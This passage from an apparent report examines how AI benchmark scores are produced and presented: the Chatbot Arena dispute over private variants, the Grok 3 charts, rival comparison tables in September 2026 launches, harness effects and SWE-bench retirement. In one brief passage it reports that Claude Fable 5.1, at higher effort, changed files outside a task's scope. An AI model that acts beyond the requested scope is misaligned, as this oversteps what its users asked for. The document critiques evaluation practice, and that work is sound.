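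It is harder to establish whether every company had the same opportunity. The arena said that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and cited its policy on unreleased models, which had been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and inferred that only some providers knew about the option. In its reply, the arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that this was unclear in the existing policy.

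Part of the dispute over open models is about which models count as open. The arena complained that the study gave open models only 8.8% of the total, when the arena's own statistics showed 40.9%. The study's current text gives 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models with downloadable weights but more restrictive licences. Together these make 38.6%, close to the arena's figure.

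The organisers' objection to the training experiment is stronger. ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so a higher win rate there does not establish that human voters would rate the model higher. The researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and arena rankings, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained specifically on arena data.

Both the researchers and the arena had a stake in the dispute. Several of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after concluding that the arena was showing Cohere's open model to users too rarely. They disclosed this, and their co-authors came from universities and a non-profit institute. The arena counted nine pre-release tests for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, though the researchers say that Cohere's private variants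 were part of their experiments and that the company had entered none before. The arena, in turn, depends on the companies it ranks. Arena (2025) counted more than 300 pre-release evaluations by April of that year, and the organisation now sells evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses.

The exchange led to some changes. The study's current text includes the confidence intervals that the arena had complained were missing. The abstract of the NeurIPS version, also titled *The Leaderboard Illusion*, attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

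### The current rules on private variants

Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, still allows a company to test several variants anonymously before a launch, with no limit on their number. The company receives the results privately and can withdraw a variant during testing. Arena has therefore not adopted the study's two main recommendations, which were to publish every score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three per provider.

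The arena has tightened the rules for its public leaderboard. A company that wants a score listed shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make that model public within two weeks. If the released model differs, the arena removes the entry until it can test the model again. Under these rules, a variant like Meta's could keep its place only if Meta released it.

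The arena now treats any score that includes pre-release votes as preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive. In 2025 it had planned to require 2,000 fresh votes, but only where a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The new rule covers more cases but doesn't specify how many votes are enough. The policy also allows the arena to list a rating after as few as 1,000 votes. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points, and choosing the best of ten identical copies would add about 17 points to the rating.

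The arena has become more open about its decisions. It keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles while the official list named only 47. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records new models and changes of method. But the written commitment to share votes has weakened. In the 2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share every vote behind the public leaderboard from July of that year so that others could reproduce it. In the 2026 version, it still invites anyone to audit the leaderboard but promises only a fraction of the data.

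## Comparison tables in launch posts and system cards

The arena dispute was about a single rating in Meta's launch post. Most launch posts also compare the new model's scores with those of its rivals, and the comparison can mislead even when every number is correct.

### The Grok 3 charts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented its Grok 3 models in a livestream in February 2025 and published a launch post on the 19th. In xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the company reported a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition held a week earlier. It described this as the result at its "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", meaning a vote among 64 attempts at each problem.

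An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing Grok 3's score with a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures.

| Model | Single attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6% | none in the comparison |

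o3-mini beat both of xAI's models on single attempts, but lost to both when only xAI's models were scored by a vote across several attempts. The competition has 30 problems, so Grok 3's 6.7-point lead amounted to two problems.

xAI had named its method and published the single-attempt scores too. Igor Babuschkin, one of its founders, replied that the company was following OpenAI's own practice. He had a point. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the launch post for o1, solid bars showed single attempts and a shaded region showed the vote among 64, and OpenAI used the same shading for o3-mini. But those charts compared OpenAI's models with one another. As Data Phoenix points out, OpenAI was showing that o3-mini's single attempts beat the older o1 even when o1 had the vote. In xAI's comparison, the vote favoured the model that xAI was launching.

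Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* counted four language-model evaluations in the Grok 3 launch, when comparable models had launched with 10 to 20. *Go Grok Yourself* noted that there was no model card and quoted a user who complained that xAI had left OpenAI's o3 out of its livestream chart. That omission is easier to defend because OpenAI had not yet released o3.

### How four companies assembled their tables

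In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1, Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. All four companies reported scores on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks. Marie traced where each company got its rivals' scores.

| Model | DeepSWE score | Source of rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | Developers' reports and public leaderboards, with some runs by Anthropic |
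| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | DataCurve's public leaderboard for DeepSWE; developers' own reports for most other tests |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | DataCurve's leaderboard for DeepSWE; a mixture of Meta's runs, leaderboards and developers' reports for other tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Mixed; several values matched Anthropic's or Google's exactly |

The four scores come from separate evaluations, and chance could account for much of their spread. With 113 tasks, the standard error of a score near 70% is up to 4.3 points, though repeated trials reduce it somewhat. The highest and lowest scores differ by eight points, and the standard error of that difference is about six points if the results are independent and about four if their correlation is 0.5. So even under identical conditions, these scores would barely separate the best model from the worst, and the top three are within two tasks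 of one another.

Each company also chose which results to emphasize. Anthropic gave the DeepSWE score in its system card for Fable 5.1 but left the benchmark out of the summary table at the start of the capabilities chapter. In OpenAI's table, two older Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, beat Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE with 69.9% and 73.7%. Anthropic's summary table does include some benchmarks on which Fable 5.1 trails. Opus 5 beats it on SWE-bench Multimodal, 59.4% to 54.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beats it on ARC-AGI-2.

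The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* omits Muse Spark 1.3, the only one of the four with a higher DeepSWE score than Astra, but includes Gemini 3.8 Flash from the same week. OpenAI did include some results in which Astra clearly lost. Astra scored 57.2% against 65.0% for Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, and 61.2 against 65.7 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The same post introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

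A company's launch table can show its competitors ahead. For Grok 4.6 in August 2026, xAI listed the best score it could find for each rival, from the developer or another public source. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* found that seven of the ten highest scores in xAI's table belonged to competitors.

### Conflicting scores for Opus 5

Opus 5 appeared as a rival or predecessor in several of the September tables, which gave it different scores on benchmarks with the same name. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer, and AutomationBench tests whether it can automate business workflows.

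| Company publishing the table | Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | Opus 5 on AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75.4% | 26.9% |
| Meta | 68.3% | 50.3% |
| OpenAI | 70.2% | 26.9% |

Part of the OSWorld disagreement arises because Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading, while OpenAI says in a footnote that it used the official settings on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. Both figures include partial credit for unfinished tasks. Anthropic reports 39.6% for the same model under strict scoring. Google copied the 75.4% from Anthropic's announcement, so its matching figure does not independently confirm the score.

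OpenAI left Fable 5.1's OSWorld score blank, which gave Astra the highest score in that row. Anthropic had reported 77.9% for Fable 5.1, above Astra's 72.6%, but on a modified version of the test. Omitting that score was reasonable, though OpenAI was less strict on BenchCAD, where it quoted Claude scores from a modified version and added a footnote.

The AutomationBench gap is harder to explain. Meta also reported 46.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic reported 19.6%. Marie thinks differences this large must come partly from the benchmark's version, the harness, the tools, the budget or the scoring. Opus 5 beats Sol in both companies' tables, so comparing models within one table may still be informative. Scores from different tables can't be meaningfully compared, since Astra's 41.4% is well above OpenAI's figure for Opus 5 but well below Meta's.

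Small differences between sources can change a ranking too. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work at the command line, Anthropic measured 24.7% for Fable 5, ahead of Sol's 22.4%. The public leaderboard lists Fable 5 at 21.4%, which puts it behind Sol. Anthropic estimates the standard error at 3.5 to 4.5 points, so neither ordering is reliable.

### What a harness can change

On an agentic benchmark, the harness carries out each action the model chooses and returns the result, until the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or text. It also determines what to keep when the record of the work grows too long for the model to read at once. Marie cites researchers who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points with their SWE-agent harness, without changing the model.

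Even a short instruction can affect a model's score if it matches the scoring rule. FrontierCode, a test of software changes, fails any solution that changes files outside the task's scope, even if the change is helpful. Anthropic found that above medium effort, Fable 5.1 made more of these unrequested changes and its score fell. An instruction to be brief reduced them, but Anthropic published the scores from runs without it. OpenAI told Astra to avoid "unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity" and reported 53.3% on the main set, against 50.9% for Fable 5.1.

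OpenAI disclosed the message in full. It said the wording resembled the instructions in Codex, its coding product, and that it had not optimised the instructions for the test. Customers who use Codex may therefore get similar behaviour. But a 2.4-point lead over a model that ran without such an instruction is weak evidence that Astra is the better programmer. Running both models with and without the message would show how much it contributed to the lead.

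Time limits and the choice of tasks also affect scores. For ProgramBench, in which a model reconstructs a program from its compiled form and documentation, Anthropic removed the usual six-hour limit. It also excluded 34 of the 200 tasks because the original programs did not reliably pass the tests. The exclusion is sensible, but Fable 5.1's score of 87.6% is not comparable with one obtained under the original rules.

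The largest discrepancy was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra, using a harness that changed two settings "to better match real-world performance". noze's *GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this with 63% from the benchmark's own evaluators. If the two settings explain the whole gap, they added about 37 points. OpenAI said the settings did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and customers may well have access to them, but a rival model tested without them would be at a serious disadvantage.

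One way to avoid these problems is to run every model in the same harness. The company Proximal did this for FrontierSWE v2, a set of 34 very long engineering and research tasks, running each model five times per task at maximum effort. Anthropic quotes the results on a scale from 0 to 1, with Fable 5.1 at 0.57, Opus 5 at 0.52, Fable 5 at 0.48 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.32. A common harness may still suit one model better than another, but no company has tuned it for its own product.

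### When quoting a rival's score is fairer

Quoting a rival's published score can be fairer than testing its model again, because the rival knows which prompts, tools and effort settings suit that model. A company running the test itself would have to work these out, and has little incentive to try hard.

When OpenAI ran HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, on three Claude models, all three scored lower than in Anthropic's system card.

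| Model | OpenAI's run | Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 58.1% | 62.1% |
| Fable 5 | 60.9% | 63.3% |
| Opus 5 | 56.4% | 59.8% |

Astra scored 63.4%, which is 2.5 points above Fable 5's score in OpenAI's run and 0.1 above its score in Anthropic's. The difference between the two runs doesn't prove that OpenAI ran the models badly. OpenAI followed what it called the intended procedure, graded the answers with its own GPT-5.4 and adjusted the scores for length. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, Opus 5 answered instead. Rerunning a rival's model allows consistent grading, though quoting the rival's published score has the advantage of a well-chosen set-up.

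The defence fails when the companies put in unequal effort and do not disclose it, because the table then partly measures how much work went into each entry. Disclosure at least lets readers allow for that. Google DeepMind said in its *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, which covers an earlier model, that it quoted two rivals at their maximum reasoning settings where such results existed and otherwise used the best available results. Readers can therefore tell that some rivals may have been tested with less reasoning time.

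### How far outsiders could check Fable 5.1 and Astra

Anthropic gives most of its settings in Fable 5.1's system card. OpenAI puts many of Astra's in footnotes to the launch post and refers readers to its system card for more on safeguards and monitoring. Neither company's documentation fully meets the four conditions for an outside check.

| Condition | Fable 5.1, in the system card | GPT-6 Astra, in the launch post |
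|---|---|---|
| Same model | Met for Fable 5.1, which is public; not for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can get | Met for most tests once general access began; not for the hacking tests that OpenAI ran without production safeguards |
| Same questions | Mostly met; some benchmarks are internal or modified | Partly met; eight rows carry the label "internal" |
| Same settings | Largely met; the card gives effort, trials and often the harness | Partly met; the table gives the best score at any effort without naming the level |
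| Known prior exposure | Partly met; the card describes some checks and one unresolved risk | Partly met; OpenAI built a newer test for one benchmark |

Like their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ from each other only in their safeguards. They scored 55.8% and 60.9%, respectively, on Terminal-Bench 4.0. This time, Anthropic printed the Mythos score in parentheses below the Fable score, which is the one ordinary customers could expect. OpenAI's hacking scores need more careful reading because Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but the public version refuses to write such attacks.

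Prior exposure may have contributed to that perfect score. OpenAI acknowledged that models might have encountered the older flaws in training, so it built a second test from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drop does not show how much exposure raised the earlier scores. But Astra still led Sol on the new test, so memory alone is unlikely to explain its lead.

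The ArXivMath benchmark is drawn from research abstracts posted in June 2026. Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos 5.1's training data runs to the same month and may contain some of those abstracts, and that the company had not checked for them. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions and marked an answer wrong if the model had retrieved it from such a source.

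Even when a developer reports detailed settings, the uncertainty can be unclear. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for its Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores, based on 660 or 990 trials. These values almost exactly match the simple formula for independent trials, but the trials cover only 66 tasks. If those tasks are a sample of the work a model might face, the standard error for Fable 5.1 could be as high as √(0.558 × 0.442 / 66), or 6.1 points. Astra's 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 would then mean very little.

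### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Sometimes the benchmark itself is flawed. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner version of SWE-bench, which grades each software repair with the project's own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic featured their scores on it in launch posts for the next 18 months. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark no longer measured the abilities of the strongest models.

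*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) summarises OpenAI's three reasons. Some tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs over an unstated detail, such as the name of a function. Others were too wide and checked for behaviour that the task did not request. Because the tasks were public, models could also have learned the solutions in training. The first two faults lower scores and the third raises them, so readers cannot tell from a single total which effect is larger.

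OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI had five software engineers review each task its audit had flagged. It concluded that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It did not publish its verdict on each task, so others cannot recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks.

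Anthropic still put SWE-bench Pro at the top of its summary table in September, with 81.2% for Fable 5.1 and 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Fable 5.1's score is from the public tasks, it is suspiciously high. Suppose 30 of every 100 tasks are broken. A model that solved all 70 sound tasks would still need to pass 11 of the broken ones to reach 81%. It might pass them because some of the faulty tests are too easy, because it guesses the unstated details, or because it has memorised the original repairs. In April, OpenAI put a warning about memorisation beside its own SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-5.5.

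Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail, including the results of reviews, the checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. He wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a private test called Expert-SWE, but did not describe the test's contents or include any rival models. An audit trail would have helped there. It would make a flawed test easier to detect, but it would not ensure that two models were tested with the same harness and the same effort. A common reporting format such as Evaluation Cards would at least make differences in settings easier to see.

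### Outside evaluators and their limits

Independent organisations can run competing models under the same conditions, but they need money and access, and both often come from the companies they assess. xAI, for example, paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4's mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* combined scores from several competitions, using its own runs and those of MathArena, an independent testing project. Grok 4 scored 88%, which Epoch AI called "a small step forward" from the 85% scored by the previous best models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini.

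An evaluator that issues one unflattering report still has an incentive to please the developer paying it. The developer can also choose which evaluator to hire and which tests to commission, so selection can happen before the evaluator starts work.

Early access creates a similar dependence. An evaluator who receives a model before launch can publish while customers are still deciding whether to buy it, but the developer can give early access to the next model to someone else. In its Astra post, OpenAI printed praise from Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, whose organisations run benchmarks that appear in the post's tables. The results may have justified their praise, but readers cannot tell from a launch post what less favourable remarks the company left out.

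Evaluators who use the public service avoid that dependence, but they may not know which model is answering. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's filters passed some prompts to Opus 4.8, and professional testers could not readily tell when this happened. The fallback rate on ProgramBench was 100%, so an outside score for Fable 5 there would have partly or wholly measured Opus 4.8.
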